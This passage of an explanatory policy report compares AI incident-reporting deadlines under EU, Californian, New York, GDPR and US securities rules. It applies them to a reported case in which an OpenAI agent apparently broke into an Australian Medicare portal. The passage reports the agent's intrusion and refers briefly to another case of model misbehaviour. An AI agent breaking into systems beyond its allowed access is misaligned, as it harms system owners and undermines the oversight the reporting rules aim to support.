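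| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved, and reasonable suspicion is enough | In use since August 2025, for companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency office: 15 days. An appropriate authority: 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident | In force since January 2026 |
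| New York's RAISE Act | The state: 72 hours | Reasonable belief or a firm finding, depending on the version (see below) | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The data protection authority: 72 hours. The people affected: without undue delay if the risk to them is high | Awareness, which regulators take to mean reasonable certainty that the breach has compromised personal data | In force since 2018 |
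| US securities rules | Investors: 4 business days | The company's own decision that a cybersecurity incident is material | In force since December 2023, for listed companies |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a July 2026 EU law that amends the AI Act, postponed the rules for those systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as toys. Before the first of those dates, Article 73 in practice applies to nothing. The furniture retailer's assistant would probably never fall under it, because answering questions about orders isn't a high-risk use.

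The code matters more for now. The AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code, which OpenAI has signed, specifies how many days they have.

When a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Under the US securities rules, the four days begin only when the company decides that investors would care about the incident. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but a slow inquiry can still delay the start by weeks. The code is much stricter, since a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the deadline. GDPR falls in between, because regulators allow a short investigation to establish whether a breach has happened before the 72 hours begin. Those hours include nights and weekends.

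The start of New York's 72-hour reporting period is less certain. Under the bill that legislators passed in 2025, the period began once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. When the governor announced the amended law that December, she described the period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by planning to count from the earlier point, when it has enough information for a reasonable belief.

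If the retailer's provider handles customer data on its behalf and suffers a breach, the provider must tell the retailer without undue delay. Regulators treat the retailer as aware of the breach only once the provider has told it. A provider that takes three weeks has probably broken its own duty, but the retailer hasn't missed any deadline, and its customers have gone three weeks without a warning. The retailer should therefore write a fixed notice period into the contract, perhaps 24 hours from the first reasonable suspicion of a breach.

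A company can responsibly report an incident before it has all the facts. OpenAI says it learned this in Australia, but two European rules already allow it. GDPR lets a company send what it knows within 72 hours and supply the rest in stages, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report.

Probably none of these periods applied to the Medicare breach, because the agent apparently reached no personal data and hurt nobody. Someone could argue that the agent committed a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, but the report would then have gone to Brussels. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, a five-day rule by 17 August and a 15-day rule by 27 August, whereas OpenAI wrote on 10 September.

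Most of these six rules require reports to a regulator. GDPR also protects the people whose data has leaked, and the securities rules protect investors. None of the six requires a laboratory whose agent has broken into a computer to tell the computer's owner. The owner is usually the one who can fix the vulnerability, so a company needs to set its own deadline for notifying them.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

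OpenAI's disclosure procedure of 16 September sets deadlines for publishing cases. One of its three tracks allows six business days, another allows twelve, and the third, for larger investigations, has no limit, according to Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site relaying a report by Axios.

Both cases in this section involved third parties, so both could have ended up on the track with no deadline. The procedure might not have revealed the Medicare breach any sooner.

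An open-ended track makes some sense for publication, because the owner of a broken system may need time to repair it. When OpenAI announced the procedure, it also published six other incidents but left out the Medicare breach, which was reasonable because Services Australia had taken the portal offline only the evening before, Australian time. An open-ended track makes no sense for private notice, because the owner needs to hear early to start repairs. Private notice and publication should have separate deadlines. A company could give itself 48 hours to tell the owner, which OpenAI says it managed in New South Wales, and set the publication date once the owner has fixed the flaw.

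As with incident response deadlines, the count of business days should start when an employee first flags a case, not when someone chooses a track.

Australian officials had to guess how the procedure applied to them. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff read about the six- and twelve-day tracks in the news and asked McDonald whether either applied to the Medicare breach. McDonald said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. That is understandable, but giving each side a veto is a poor arrangement, because a victim may also be embarrassed and want the matter kept quiet for good. It is better to agree on a publication date and extend it only if the flaw is still unfixed.

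### Australia's plans

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would be able to fine AI companies heavily if they don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, lists prompt notice as one of six duties under consideration. The others include independent tests of models and published safety frameworks. Reports might also cover misbehaviour by a model, which could include a case like the wiki.

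None of this is law yet. The government expects to take its AI standards to parliament in 2027, and in November it hadn't decided how quickly companies would have to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting duty, and OpenAI has also asked for clear incident-reporting rules in US law. Besides serving public safety, a fixed rule would benefit the companies by protecting them from accusations of having guessed wrong and by binding their competitors too.

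Two choices would have mattered more in June than the number of days allowed for notice, though that number will attract the most attention. The law should start the notice period at reasonable suspicion, and it should require notice to the system's owner as well as the regulator. It should also name one government address that someone monitors at all hours. OpenAI chose a bad inbox, and a named address would make the right one in Australia much easier to find.

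### What early notice costs

The most obvious drawback of early notice is false alarms. A company that searches billions of old runs will find many events that only look like break-ins. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search turns up 1,000 possible intrusions, of which 50 are real. If the company warns everyone immediately, 950 organisations will investigate false alarms. At two days' work each, they will waste 1,900 days, and their security teams will take the next warning less seriously. If the company first spends up to 48 hours checking each case, and the checks rule out 90% of the false alarms but none of the real intrusions, it will send 145 notices, of which about a third are real.

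A short check is therefore worth the wait, but a month-long one is not, because most of the benefit comes from the first look at the records and the owner can often settle the rest faster with its own logs. If the evidence suggests that the flaw is still open or that someone is still inside, the company should send the notice before the check. The earlier calculation about suspicion gives the same answer, since the loss from delay is then highest.

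Another worry is that a notice could help criminals exploit the flaw it describes. This is a good reason to delay publication, but a poor reason to delay telling the owner. Microsoft kept EchoLeak quiet while fixing it, but Microsoft owned the affected system. In the Australian case, the flaw was kept from the owner. Whoever reports a flaw can also leave the technical details out of the first message, ask the owner for a secure contact, and send the method there.

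Legal liability is the hardest of these problems, because a notice can be an admission. When Albanese announced the breach, he said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In the end, the Australian Federal Police didn't open an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. But a lawyer advising OpenAI in August would have had good reason to ask for more time. The government's review adds to the pressure by suggesting a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Under such a law, each early report might help prosecutors build a case against the company.

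HeadTopics reports that the review recommends giving companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. This is sensible if the protection is narrow. It could reduce the fine for the breach and prevent prosecutors from treating a prompt notice as an admission of guilt. It shouldn't stop the owner from recovering the cost of repairs or excuse a company that ignored warnings before the break-in.

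Careful wording also reduces the risk. A first notice only needs to cover what the agent did and when, how it got in, what the owner should do now, what the sender doesn't yet know and when the next update will come. It should separate findings from guesses. OpenAI's email to Services Australia did this well. The company wrote that its review had "found no evidence" that the model had accessed personal information, which would remain true even if somebody found such evidence later, whereas a statement that no data was taken might turn out to be false.

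The sender should count a notice as delivered only when a person with the authority to act has replied. OpenAI technically notified Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, but nobody there knew until Friday afternoon. If nobody replies within a few hours, the sender should telephone, and then try the national cybersecurity agency. In Australia that agency is part of the Signals Directorate, which contacted OpenAI the day after first hearing of the breach.
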